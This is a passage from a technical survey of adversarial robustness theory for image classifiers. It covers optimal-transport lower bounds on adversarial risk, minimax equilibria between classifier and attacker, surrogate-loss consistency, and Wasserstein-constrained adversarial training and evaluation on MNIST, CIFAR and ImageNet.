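Dai and colleagues find a much larger gap with more than two classes than with two. We can't estimate the multiclass limit from pairs of classes alone. Suppose there are three equally common classes, and one half of each class conflicts with half of one other class, while its other half conflicts with half of the remaining class. R* is 25% for any two of the classes on their own, but 50% for all three, because the attacker can then pair every image with one from another class.

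Dai and colleagues describe the difference as a game with hints. The attacker gives the classifier an altered image and a shortlist of m classes that includes the true one. If the attacker can choose the shortlist after seeing the image, the classifier's lowest possible error equals the bound from groups of at most m images. The attacker is weaker if the shortlist can depend only on the class. In the three-class example, the attacker needs one shortlist for half the images in a class and another for the rest. On real data, Dai and colleagues found that combining the results for pairs of classes gave a very loose bound.

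### What a sample can hide

R* can be 0 for a sample without being 0 for the population. As an extreme example, suppose that both classes consist of random noise, with each of the 3,072 colour values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The classes are identical, so R* is 50% even without an attacker. Now draw 5,000 images from each class and let ε = 0.45 under an ℓ∞ budget. Two images conflict if none of their values differ by more than 0.9. The probability of this is 99% for a single value, but only about 4 in 10¹⁴ for all 3,072. The chance of finding any conflict among the 25 million pairs is about one in a million, so the computed R* would almost certainly be 0, as it was for the real images.

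Under an ℓ2 budget, R* for the noise images would rise suddenly. Distances concentrate in high dimensions, and here nearly all of them lie between 21 and 24. The sample would have almost no conflicts up to a budget of about 10.6, but R* would be close to 50% at 11.

Real images have far more structure than noise because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so their classes may really be well separated. To show this, we need to know both the distance between classes and whether images of the same class lie closer together than images of different classes, which is not the case for noise.

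A value above zero is more informative because, after the correction for sampling error given earlier (about 2 percentage points for 4,000 images), it is a lower bound for the population. This supports García Trillos and colleagues' proposal to compute R* before choosing the budget for adversarial training, since training networks to test many budgets takes a lot of computation. A high R* can rule out a budget as too large, but a value of zero gives little guidance.

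Pydi and Jog also thought it unreasonable to expect perfect robustness on the true distribution at large budgets, so they computed a second set of limits in which a cloud of Gaussian noise replaces each image. The earlier Gaussian formula gives Q((Δ/2 − ε)/σ) as the lowest risk for two clouds a distance Δ apart, where σ is the noise's standard deviation in each coordinate. They paired clouds from one class with clouds from the other and averaged this risk over the pairs, which gives a lower bound for the noisy data. The 25% in the table is for σ equal to half the average distance between images of different classes.

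This much noise makes the result hard to apply to photographs. For two clouds at the average distance, the formula becomes Q(1 − ε/σ), which is 16% without an attacker (ε = 0). To reach 25% at ε = 3, σ must be about 9, so the noise in each colour value is about nine times the full range from black (0) to white (1).

Pydi and Jog interpret the 25% as a limit on any algorithm trained with this kind of noise, but it applies to the error on noisy inputs. A classifier trained on noisy images can still be attacked on the original ones, for which the computed limit at this budget is zero.

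### Central limit theorems

Kim and Kwon study how the lowest risk computed from a sample relates to the population's. The hard budget complicates this because a tiny shift in the data can change the risk abruptly. In their example of three single points, the lowest risk drops from 2/3 to 1/3, and a sequence of datasets can converge to the original while its lowest risk stays at 1/3. Kim and Kwon note that the risk is upper semicontinuous, so as datasets converge, their lowest risks can stay below that of the dataset they approach, but not above it.

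The theorems therefore use the smoother costs mentioned earlier. Such a cost must depend only on the difference between the two inputs, be continuous, symmetric and strictly convex, and grow faster than the distance. It must also satisfy a geometric condition on its shape. Powers of the Euclidean distance, (d/ε)^p with p > 1, qualify. Powers of the ℓ∞ distance don't appear to, because they aren't strictly convex, so the theorems don't directly cover a smoothed version of the ℓ∞ budgets commonly used on CIFAR-10.

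Let Rₙ be the lowest risk on a random sample of n examples under such a cost. The first theorem is

√n (Rₙ − E[Rₙ]) → N(0, Var g(X, Y)),

where N denotes a normal distribution and g is the optimal potential, which must be unique. Its values lie between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most ¼. For large n, the standard error of Rₙ is therefore at most about 1/(2√n), or 0.8 percentage points for 4,000 images.

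Random variation between samples is thus a minor problem. The bias can be much larger. In the noise example, nearly every sample gives the same wrong result. This theorem doesn't cover the bias because it compares Rₙ with the average result for samples of the same size.

The second theorem compares the sample with the population only after adding random noise to both. The difference between their lowest risks, multiplied by √n, then approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. The noise must have a symmetric density with more derivatives than half the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 this means more than 1,536 derivatives, which Gaussian noise has. The data must not have heavy tails, the edges of the class distributions must have no volume, and the optimal potential for the noisy problem must be unique.

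Kim and Kwon prove that the potential is unique for two classes that have densities and connected supports, provided the attacker leaves some mass unmerged. If the attacker merges all the mass, we can add a constant to one class's potential and subtract it from the other's without losing optimality. The variance in the theorem depends on this constant, so it is no longer well defined. For three or more classes, uniqueness remains an assumption.

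Adding noise can't reduce the lowest achievable risk, because a classifier for the original inputs could add the same noise before classifying them. An upper confidence limit for the noisy problem is therefore also an upper limit for the original one, under the same smooth cost. But heavy noise may make this limit too high to be useful, and the theorem doesn't establish how large n must be for the normal approximation to hold.

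Kim and Kwon also bound the excess risk, which is how much worse a classifier optimal for the sample does on the population than the best possible classifier. The excess risk is at most a constant times the W1 distance between sample and population. If the data have a finite third moment, the expected excess risk shrinks at least as fast as the following rates.

| Dimensions d | Rate for n examples |
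|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) · √log(1 + n) |
| 3 or more | n^(−1/d) |

With d = 3,072, halving this bound takes 2³⁰⁷² times as many examples. If the data are bounded and have a lower effective dimension, roughly that dimension replaces d. Even with an effective dimension of 20, halving the bound takes about a million times as many examples. These are upper bounds on the excess risk, so a learner that makes good use of the structure of images may need far fewer examples.

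### What could explain the gap

Too little data probably explains part of the error on new images. In the earlier Gaussian example, no learner given ten examples could get its error under attack below 30%, although R* was practically zero. But Bhagoji and colleagues compared their networks' error under attack with R* on the training images themselves, so a lack of data doesn't explain why the networks' error was higher.

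A network may also be too limited to represent a good classifier. In principle, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so if no images conflict, some network classifies all of them correctly under attack, though it might have to be impractically large. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) tested different architectures and found that training got closer to the limit with some than with others. The choice of activation function, which transforms the output of each unit, made almost no difference.

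The same paper examines whether the surrogate loss is to blame. Networks train on cross-entropy, which is −log q when the network gives the true class a probability of q. For two classes, the paper computes the lowest possible cross-entropy under attack by minimising

−Σ p_v log q_v,

where p_v is again the probability of example v and q_v its guaranteed chance of a correct answer, under the same constraints as before.

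Trained networks came close to the lowest possible cross-entropy but didn't reach it, at least at budgets where robust classification was possible. The gap was much smaller than for the error rate. This can happen because a tiny change in q, the probability assigned to the correct class, can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If q falls from 0.51 to 0.49, cross-entropy rises only from 0.67 to 0.71, but a classifier that picks the more probable class now makes an error. The surrogate loss therefore explains part of the gap in error rates, but it can't explain all of it because the networks didn't minimize cross-entropy either.

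Bhagoji and colleagues also used the optimal probabilities from this calculation as training targets in place of the usual labels. At some budgets, this improved convergence and performance on new images. Changing the targets doesn't give the network more capacity or more images, so at least part of the gap seems to come from the training procedure.

Ambiguous labels explain little of the gap in these datasets, because conflicts at 8/255 are rare or absent. But the population may include pictures between two classes that are missing from the data, and an attack could produce one. One way to investigate this is to ask people what they see, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) included a human evaluation. If people still recognise the original class in an attacked image, the network's answer is wrong, but if they agree with the network, the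 attack has probably changed what the image shows.

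## The game between classifier and attacker

The attacker in the evasion model sees the classifier before altering any input. This looks like a large advantage, because a designer who knew the attack in advance could use the Bayes classifier for the attacked classes. To find out how much the order matters, we can treat the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains what the other loses. The designer picks the region A where the classifier answers "class 1". The attacker picks new class distributions p′ and q′ within W∞ distance ε of the originals. For equally common classes, the attacker's payoff is the error rate

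r(A, p′, q′) = ½[p′(A) + q′(Aᶜ)].

If the designer commits first, the attacker picks the worst attack on A, and the lowest error the designer can guarantee is R*. If the attacker commits first, the designer replies with the Bayes classifier for p′ and q′, so the attacker can force at most the highest Bayes error among the allowed attacks. Committing first never helps, so this value is at most R*. By a minimax theorem, the two values are equal.

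For two equally common classes, the equality follows from earlier results. The Bayes error of the attacked classes is ½(1 − TV(p′, q′)), and D_ε is the smallest total variation distance the attacker can leave between them. An attacker who commits first can therefore force an error of ½(1 − D_ε), which is R*. Pydi and Jog also prove the equality for unequal class frequencies, in any space with the midpoint property.

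The order of moves does matter if we restrict either side. In the earlier example with class 0 at 0 and class 1 split between −2ε and 2ε, an attacker limited to maps forces an error of ½ when moving second but only ¼ when moving first. In the triangle with side 1.9, a designer limited to deterministic classifiers has an error of 2/3 when moving first and ½ when moving second.

### The pair that is hardest to tell apart

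In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium is pure if neither side chooses at random. A single choice of p′ and q′ counts as pure even if the attacker splits mass to produce it. Here an equilibrium consists of the two attacked distributions that are hardest to tell apart, which statisticians call a least favourable pair, and a classifier that does as well as possible against every attack.

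On the eight points with ε = 1, the attack that creates ties at 2, 3 and 7 gives a least favourable pair. This attack and the threshold at 2.5 form an equilibrium with an error of 3/8, so neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

In a zero-sum game, any optimal choice by one side forms an equilibrium with any optimal choice by the other, so any optimal classifier could replace the threshold. But a best reply to the least favourable pair may be far from optimal. An example is the earlier classifier that outputs "class 1" at 2 and "class 0" at 3. Knowing the hardest attack is therefore not enough to find a robust classifier.

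Pydi and Jog prove that an optimal attack and an optimal region both exist in Euclidean space. Frank and Niles-Weed restate this theorem with the added condition that both classes have densities. In more general spaces with midpoints, Pydi and Jog guarantee an optimal attack only when the classes are equally common, and they don't guarantee an optimal region. Even then, each side has choices that come as close to optimal as we like.

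### Huber's robust tests

The idea of a least favourable pair comes from robust statistics. In the 1960s, Peter Huber studied how to decide between two hypotheses when the distribution under each is known only approximately. For certain neighbourhoods of the two assumed distributions, he found a pair of distributions, one from each neighbourhood, whose best test also controls the error for every other distribution in the neighbourhoods. If a small share of the data may be arbitrary, this test limits how much any single observation can influence the decision.

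Huber and Volker Strassen generalised the result in 1973. For a set of possible distributions, let v(A) be the largest probability that any of them gives to A. The function v is 2-alternating if

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

for all sets A and B. Under some technical conditions, the Huber–Strassen theorem guarantees a least favourable pair if this holds for both hypotheses.

In the evasion game, the possible distributions of a class form a W∞ ball, and v(A) = p(A⊕ε). Pydi and Jog prove that this v is 2-alternating in Euclidean space and use Huber–Strassen theory to show that a pure equilibrium exists. The 2-alternating inequality is the same submodularity that makes unions and intersections of optimal regions optimal.

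The Huber–Strassen theorem also provides a single pair that is least favourable for all class frequencies, so the attacker doesn't need to know how common each class is. In the eight-point example, suppose each class 0 point has weight w₀ and each class 1 point has weight w₁. The attack above forces an error of 3·min(w₀, w₁) whatever the weights are. No attack can force more, because one classifier loses only points 1, 2 and 6, and another loses only points 3, 4 and 8.

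The inequality can fail when the average move is limited. Suppose half of a class is at 0, half is at 5, and the average move may be at most 1. Let A contain the points 1 and 2, and let B contain 2 and 7. Moving the half at 0 to the point 1 uses ½ of the allowed average, and the remaining ½ is enough to move a sixth of the class from 5 to 2, so v(A) = 2/3. Reaching B takes a move of 2 from either place, so v(B) = ½. Similar calculations give v(A ∪ B) = ¾ and v(A ∩ B) = ½, which add up to 5/4, more than v(A) + v(B) = 7/6.

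Gao, Xie and colleagues (2018) therefore take a different approach in *Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*. For each hypothesis, they allow any distribution that can be reached from the observed samples by moving probability mass a limited distance on average. They also replace the 0-1 loss with a convex approximation. With this loss, some least favourable pair of distributions puts all its mass on the observed points, so a finite convex programme can find it. The uncertainty comes from limited data rather than an attacker, but the mathematical game is similar.

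### Pure and mixed equilibria

Pinot and colleagues prove that their game, in which the attacker incurs a penalty for moving inputs, has no pure equilibrium even with two classes. This penalty explains the apparent conflict with Pydi and Jog's result.

Penalizing the attacker for moving data can make the two players' best replies cycle. Suppose class 0 is at 0, class 1 is at 2, both are equally common, and ε = 1. The attacker loses 0.2 times the share of data moved. If the classifier answers "class 0" at 1, the attacker moves class 1 there and leaves class 0 alone, since moving it would incur a penalty without causing an error. Only class 1 data then arrives at 1, so the designer prefers to answer "class 1" there. The attacker's best reply is to move class 0 instead, and the cycle starts again. Without the penalty, the attacker can move both classes to 1, which makes both answers there equally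 good for the designer and ends the cycle.

In the game with the penalty, randomising helps the designer by lowering the attacker's payoff, though it doesn't reduce the error rate. Against a fixed answer at 1, the attacker moves half the data and gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the classifier tosses a coin at 1, the attacker has to move all the data to force the same 50% error, which doubles the penalty and leaves a payoff of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

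In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) find mixed equilibria, which allow random choices. Their designer draws a classifier at random from a parametrised family, such as networks of one architecture. Randomising can help within such a family, as it did with the two flawed classifiers earlier. Pydi and Jog allow every decision region, so their designer doesn't need to randomise. They also point out that the minimax theorem behind the mixed-equilibrium result doesn't apply to arbitrary regions.

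| Result | Designer's choice | Attacker's choice | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | any deterministic classifier | maps within the budget, with a penalty for moving | no pure one |
| Meunier and colleagues | random draw from a parametrised family | random moves within the budget | mixed |
| Pydi and Jog | any region, two classes | any distributions within the budget, no penalty | pure |

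### The losses used in training

Networks train on a surrogate loss because minimising the error rate directly is too hard computationally. For two classes, the network gives each input a score f(x), and a positive score means "class 1". The loss is φ(f(x)) for a class 1 input and φ(−f(x)) for a class 0 input, where φ is a non-increasing function. A common choice is the logistic loss, φ(s) = log(1 + e^(−s)), which is cross-entropy for two classes.

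If class 1 makes up a share η of the data at some input, the lowest average loss there is

C(η) = min over s of [ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s)].

For the logistic loss, C(η) is the entropy −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η), with natural logarithms. It is largest at η = 1/2, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69.

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the lowest surrogate risk under attack equals the largest average of C(η′) that the attacker can produce by moving the classes within the budget, where η′ is the share of class 1 after the attack. So committing first is no disadvantage for the classifier under these losses either. The function φ only has to be non-negative, never increase, approach zero for large scores and satisfy a mild continuity condition. It need not be convex, and the classes need not have densities.

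The main difficulty in the proof is that the surrogate risk isn't convex in f if φ isn't convex. Frank and Niles-Weed replace φ(f) and φ(−f) with two non-negative functions h₁ and h₀ that need only satisfy ηh₁ + (1 − η)h₀ ≥ C(η) for every η. The new problem is convex, so they can apply a standard duality theorem. They then show that the optimal h₁ and h₀ come from some score function f, so the replacement doesn't lower the minimum.

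They also find an attack that is optimal for every such loss. They construct it with the exponential loss, e^(−s), and use it to build optimal scores for the other losses. On the eight points, the attack that creates ties at 2, 3 and 7 is optimal for all these losses. Three quarters of the data end up in ties, so the lowest logistic risk is ¾ log 2, or about 0.52.

According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), every attack that is optimal for the surrogate is also optimal for the 0-1 loss. The converse is false. Suppose one class 0 input is at 0, two class 1 inputs are at 2, and ε = 1. Moving the class 0 input and one class 1 input to 1 forces one error in three, the maximum possible. Moving all three inputs to 1 forces the same error but raises the lowest achievable logistic risk from 0.46 to 0.64, because the second class 1 input also becomes ambiguous.

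Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that these results help explain transfer attacks, in which inputs altered to fool one network also fool another. A least favourable pair depends only on the data, and it forces an error of at least R* on every classifier, including ones the attacker has never seen. But when R* is zero, as it is for the CIFAR-10 images at the usual budgets, this bound does not guarantee any error. Transfer between networks on such data must have another cause, such as flaws the networks share.

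### When a low surrogate risk is misleading

A surrogate loss is consistent if driving the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. The logistic loss and most other common convex losses are consistent without an attacker, but no convex loss is consistent for every data distribution under attack.

For a counterexample, suppose both classes lie entirely at 0 and are equally common, so R* = ½ at any budget. A score of zero everywhere attains the lowest logistic risk, log 2 ≈ 0.693. Now let the score be 0.01 to the right of 0 and −0.01 elsewhere. The attacker moves class 0 slightly to the right and leaves class 1 where it is, so the classifier gets everything wrong. Yet its logistic risk under attack is only log(1 + e^0.01) ≈ 0.698. As the scores shrink towards zero, the surrogate risk approaches its minimum while the adversarial risk stays at 100%.

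A convex loss allows this because a score of zero is optimal at a tie, and tiny scores of either sign are almost as good. The sign doesn't matter at a tie without an attacker, since either answer is wrong half the time. But if positive and negative scores lie next to each other, an attacker can move examples from both classes to points where they are misclassified.

This can also happen when the classes differ. In Frank's earlier example of evenly spread inputs, where the more common class changes at zero, an optimal attack at ε = 0.2 makes the classes equally likely between −0.2 and 0.2, and R* is 40%. If the scores in that range are tiny and switch sign over very short distances, the logistic risk can approach its minimum while the adversarial risk is near 55%.

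Many thresholds are optimal in that example, and this lack of uniqueness makes a convex loss unreliable. For classes with densities, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* shows that convex losses that are consistent without an attacker stay consistent under attack exactly when the robust Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives part of the reason. If the classifier is unique in this sense, ties between the classes have probability zero under some attack that is optimal for the surrogate. The best score is then non-zero at almost every attacked input, so a near-optimal score can't freely change sign. For two equally common Gaussian classes with equal variances, the logistic loss is therefore consistent until ε reaches half the distance between the means.

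Another remedy is a loss that penalises scores near zero. Let φ(s) be 1 for negative scores, fall in a straight line to 0 at s = 1, and remain 0 after that. At a tie, a score of zero has a loss of 1, while a score of 1 has an average loss of ½. The tiny scores in the counterexample then have a surrogate risk of nearly 1, twice the minimum, so minimising the risk rules them out. Frank and Niles-Weed later showed that a loss is consistent for all data exactly when φ(0) > C(½), where C(½) is the lowest possible average loss at a tie. A convex loss can't satisfy this condition, because a score of zero is always optimal at a tie. However, the sloped loss is flat for negative scores, so gradient-based training can't learn from inputs that the network misclassifies.

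### Cross-entropy with many classes

The earlier calculation of the lowest cross-entropy for two classes extends to any number of classes. García Trillos and García Trillos show that, under a distance budget, the minimum is

min −Σ ∫ log ψ_i dμ_i, with Σ ψ_i(x_i) ≤ 1 for every group of inputs that can meet.

Here ψ_i(x), written q_v earlier, is the guaranteed probability of the true class for an input x of class i. For the triangle with side 1.9, the guaranteed probability is 1/2 at each corner, so the lowest cross-entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69. With side 1.7, the guaranteed probability falls to 1/3 and the lowest cross-entropy rises to log 3 ≈ 1.10.

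The optimal classifier has an explicit form for any transport cost c that the attacker incurs. Write φ_i = log ψ_i for the optimal potentials, which are now functions of the input and not losses. The best score for class i at an altered input x̃ is

s_i(x̃) = sup [φ_i(x) − c(x, x̃)],

where the supremum is over original inputs x of class i, and the classifier names class i with probability

f_i(x̃) = exp(s_i(x̃)) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x̃)).

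Networks use the same softmax formula to turn scores into probabilities. Under a distance budget, exp(s_i(x̃)) is the largest guarantee for any class i input that could have reached x̃. As with the 0-1 loss, these values add up to at most 1, so dividing by their sum never lowers them and every guarantee still holds.

In the example with one class 0 input and two class 1 inputs, the classifier gives class 0 a probability of 1/3 at the meeting place. For the 0-1 loss, it is best to give class 0 zero probability there, but this would make the cross-entropy loss infinite for the class 0 input.

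García Trillos and García Trillos also rewrite the attacker's side as a generalised barycentre problem, like the one for the 0-1 loss. A Kullback–Leibler term in the objective, which compares each attacked class with the covering measure λ, replaces the requirement that λ be at least as large as every attacked class. For a fixed attack, the best λ is the sum of the attacked classes. Substituting this sum shows that, under a distance budget, the lowest cross-entropy equals the largest conditional entropy of the class given the altered input, taken over all allowed attacks. The attacker therefore tries to make the altered input as uninformative as possible about the class.

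A family of losses connects the two cases. If v is the probability of the true class, the loss is

(1 − v^(1−α)) / (1 − α).

At α = 0 this is 1 − v, the 0-1 loss for a randomised classifier, and as α approaches 1 it becomes cross-entropy. The loss never decreases as α rises, so R* is a lower bound on cross-entropy, though often a loose one. For the triangle with side 1.7, R* is 0.67, while the minimum cross-entropy is 1.10. Values of α between 0 and 1 give tighter bounds than R* and are useful when the cross-entropy problem is hard to solve.

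García Trillos and García Trillos computed these bounds for 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, under Euclidean and ℓ∞ budgets. The bounds rose with both ε and α. They limited the groups to two or three images, and the choice again made little difference at small budgets. It matters more at large budgets, because the computed cross-entropy can't exceed log 2 with only pairs, while complete confusion among four classes gives log 4, or about 1.39. Their solver did not converge for cross-entropy under large ℓ∞ budgets.

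In a computed example with 60 synthetic points in three classes, the optimal classifiers for cross-entropy and the 0-1 loss differed noticeably only near class boundaries, where the cross-entropy classifier tended to give more probability to a point's own class.

Under a distance budget ε, the optimal classifier for cross-entropy may not be unique, even though the loss is strictly convex. The attacker can't move data further than ε, so the classifier's probabilities at points more than ε from every original input don't affect the risk.

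### When a continuous classifier is optimal

A network with the usual activation functions computes a continuous score, but the best score under a distance budget may have to jump. Suppose class 0 is evenly spread from −2 to −1 and class 1 from 1 to 2, and the attacker can move each point by at most ε = 1. The attacker can then bring the classes together only at 0, from the end points −1 and 1, which have zero probability. Under the hinge loss, which for a score s is max(0, 1 − s) for class 1 and max(0, 1 + s) for class 0, a score of −1 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right has zero risk under attack. A continuous score cannot jump at 0, so it always has some risk, but a steeper slope there can bring the risk as close to zero as we like.

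Carlier and Sylvestre (2025), in *On a Class of Adversarial Classification Problems which admit a Continuous Solution*, give conditions under which a continuous score is optimal for two classes. The inputs must lie in a compact space, and the attacker's transport cost must vary continuously with the original and altered inputs. The losses must be convex, never rise as the score moves towards the correct class, and grow without limit as it moves away. The logistic and hinge losses meet these conditions. A distance budget fails the continuity condition because its cost jumps from 0 to ∞ at ε, but Carlier and Sylvestre prove that even then the order of play doesn't matter.

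The proof starts with continuous scores h whose risks approach the minimum. For each class i, with loss l_i and transport cost c_i, the attacker's best payoff from an original input x is

max over z of [l_i(h(z)) − c_i(x, z)].

If x moves slightly, this payoff changes by at most as much as the cost does, however steep h is. The same bound holds for every score in the sequence, so a subsequence of the payoffs converges to a continuous limit. Carlier and Sylvestre then recover an optimal continuous score from that limit.

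When the attacker's cost of moving an input from x to x̃ is d(x, x̃)/τ, the formula for the cross-entropy classifier gives a more precise result. García Trillos and García Trillos show that each of the optimal classifier's probabilities then changes by at most 1/τ per unit of distance. With τ = 10, for example, moving an input by one unit changes the probability of any class by at most 0.1.

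## Training against a transport-bounded attacker

In practice, a designer can't search over all classifiers. They have a network with adjustable weights θ and n training examples, so the minimax problem becomes

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max ℓ(θ; x′, y_i), with each maximum over all x′ within ε of x_i.

Ordinary adversarial training amounts to training against the worst distribution within W∞ distance ε of the training data. The examples can be attacked separately because how far one moves doesn't limit how far another can move.

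### Searching for the worst input

Training alternates between an inner step, which looks for an x′ with a high loss, and an outer step, which adjusts the weights to lower that loss. If the inner step finds the true maximum, the outer step also lowers the worst-case loss.

The fastest inner search is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓℓ). Weigand and colleagues explain that the idea comes from linear models, where the worst point in an ℓ∞ ball is always a corner. PGD takes many smaller steps. Weigand and colleagues show that, as the steps shrink, the path of such a search approaches a curve that raises the loss as fast as possible at a limited speed. That curve can still end at a local maximum.

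A network's loss is not linear, so a single gradient step can miss a much higher loss within the budget. Suppose the loss at an input is 0.2 and rises gently to 0.3 one unit to the right, but climbs steeply to 2 near the left end of the budget. The gradient at the input points right, so the search finds only the loss of 0.3, and training never adapts the weights to the attack on the left.

No efficient search is likely to avoid such mistakes entirely. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding the worst input is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A low training loss can mean that the network is robust or that the search no longer finds its weak points.

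*OTAD* (Gai, Wang and Zhang, 2024) tested two MNIST networks trained with the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Under the mildest setting of a gradient-free attack, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 72.5% for the network trained with PGD, and from 97.7% to 0% for the one trained with single-step attacks. These figures suggest how much a poor inner search during training can reduce robustness, though they don't measure robustness at 0.1 because the attack wasn't limited to that budget.

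### A price on movement

Sinha and colleagues limit the average move instead. Let c(x, x₀) = ‖x − x₀‖² be the squared Euclidean distance, with an infinite cost for changing the label, and let ρ be the largest average cost the attacker may incur. (Since ρ is a squared distance, it corresponds to ε².)

Finding the worst distribution under this limit is also intractable for a network. Sinha and colleagues therefore charge the attacker a price γ per unit of cost, which gives each input the surrogate loss

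φ_γ(θ; x₀) = max over x of [ ℓ(θ; x) − γ c(x, x₀) ].

By definition, ℓ(θ; x) ≤ φ_γ(θ; x₀) + γ c(x, x₀) for every x and x₀. Averaging this inequality over any transport plan within the budget gives

worst-case average loss ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ.

This holds for every γ ≥ 0. For continuous losses and costs, the lowest value of the right-hand side over γ equals the worst-case loss, by the duality theorem that Sinha and colleagues use.

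For example, take two equally common inputs whose loss rises by 3 and by 1 per unit of distance moved. With a penalty of γ per unit of squared distance, the attacker moves them by 3/(2γ) and 1/(2γ), and the bound on the added loss is γρ + 5/(4γ). If ρ = 0.04, the bound is smallest when γ is about 5.6. The moves are then 0.27 and 0.09, and the added loss is 0.45. An attacker who could move each input by at most 0.2 would add only 0.40, because they couldn't move the more sensitive input farther by moving the other one less.

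The penalty γ‖x − x₀‖² also makes the inner search easier. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. Along any line, the loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most L, while the penalty curves upwards at a rate of 2γ. If γ exceeds L/2, the loss minus the penalty is concave with a single peak, and gradient ascent from the original input quickly converges to that peak. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ ≥ L, for any transport cost that curves at a rate of at least 1. This guarantee doesn't cover ReLU networks, because their gradients jump and no finite L exists. Smooth activations such as ELU avoid this problem.

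The training procedure is as follows.

```
Input: training data, price γ, step size α
Repeat:
  1. Draw an example (x_0, y).
  2. Starting from x_0, take gradient steps that raise
     ℓ(θ; x, y) - γ‖x - x_0‖², and call the end point x̂.
  3. Replace θ by θ - α ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x̂, y).
```

Sinha and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and a large enough transport penalty, the procedure approaches a stationary point of the average surrogate loss at the same rate as ordinary training. This point may not be the global minimum. Stopping the inner search early adds a fixed error that longer training doesn't reduce. Their implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as other adversarial training methods.

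### The guarantee on worst-case loss

The designer chooses the penalty γ, which determines the budget. Under that penalty, the worst attack on the training data moves points by an average squared distance ρ̂, and the bound is tight when the budget equals ρ̂.

Sinha and colleagues extend the bound from the training data to the population P₀. If the loss is bounded, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), for all weights, prices and budgets at once,

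max E_P[ℓ(θ; X)] ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σ φ_γ(θ; x_i) + error term,

where the maximum is over all distributions P with transport cost at most ρ from P₀. The error term depends on t. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n but grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out when they plot the bound. One can avoid it by applying the duality theorem directly to a test set, but the result then covers only attacks on that set.

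This bound, like any upper bound under an average limit, also holds for an attacker who can move every input by up to ε = √ρ. If ℓ is cross-entropy, the bound also limits the error rate. A misclassified input has a predicted probability of at most ½ for its true class, so its loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Dividing the bound by 0.69 therefore gives an upper limit on adversarial risk. For example, a certified loss of 0.1 limits the error rate to about 14%. If the certified loss is above 0.69, the limit exceeds 100% and gives no information about errors.

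In the 2017 experiments on MNIST, every method kept at least 99% accuracy on clean digits. The network trained with a transport penalty made fewer errors under small PGD attacks than three networks trained with other gradient-based attacks, but more under large ones. Even with the chosen penalty, the inner maximization problem was concave for only 98% of the training images, so the theory didn't fully cover the experiment.

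*MixTrain* (2018), a paper on training verifiable networks, objects that the bound is useful only for very small budgets, such as a Euclidean distance of 0.1. This is about 1% of the average Euclidean norm of an MNIST image. By comparison, Bhagoji and colleagues could still train networks on MNIST at a budget of 3.8. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also describes the guarantee as covering small perturbations.

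The method is limited because larger budgets ρ call for a smaller transport penalty γ, but below a certain γ the inner problem is no longer concave and the search can miss the maximum. Keeping γ large preserves the guarantee but loosens the bound. In the example with two inputs, suppose the designer can establish concavity only for γ ≥ 20. The bound on the added loss is then 0.86 at ρ = 0.04, where the true value is 0.45, and 20 at ρ = 1, where the true value is 2.2.

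### Spending an average budget on a test set

We can also use an average budget to test a finished classifier. Under 0-1 loss, the attacker's problem is simple once we know how far each input is from the nearest misclassified point. The best attack moves the inputs with the shortest distances first and continues until the budget runs out.

Suppose four equally common inputs are at distances 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 from the nearest misclassified point, and ε = 1. If each move is limited to 1, the attacker can cause errors on the first two inputs, for an error rate of 50%. If only the average distance moved is limited to 1, causing errors on the first three inputs uses 0.75 of that limit. The remaining 0.25 is enough to move a third of the last input's mass, which raises the error rate to 83%. With a W2 limit of 1, which limits the average squared distance to 1, the error rate is 76%.

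Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, turn this into an attack on neural networks. The first stage collects candidate points for each image. Their own search steps towards each of the most likely wrong classes until the network makes an error, then repeatedly halves the last step to find a closer error. The second stage uses a linear programme to divide each image's mass among its candidates, maximising the error within the budget. For N images, some optimal solution uses at most N + 1 points, so at most one image has to be split.

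The table gives the accuracy of one ResNet-18 network per dataset. Distances between images are ℓ∞, and ε is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks that move each image by at most ε. W-PGD is an earlier attack that limits the average distance images move and sends each image to a single point.

| Dataset | No attack | AutoAttack, limit on each move | W-PGD, W2 budget | Le and colleagues, W2 budget |
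|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 46.7% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 14.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet | 52.9% | 25.3% | 15.3% | 2.7% |

Point-by-point attacks miss images whose nearest error is slightly more than ε away. The new attack can reach them with budget it saves on images that need only a short move and on images it skips because moving them would use too much. Splitting an image contributes very little, because one image out of 10,000 accounts for at most 0.01 percentage points.

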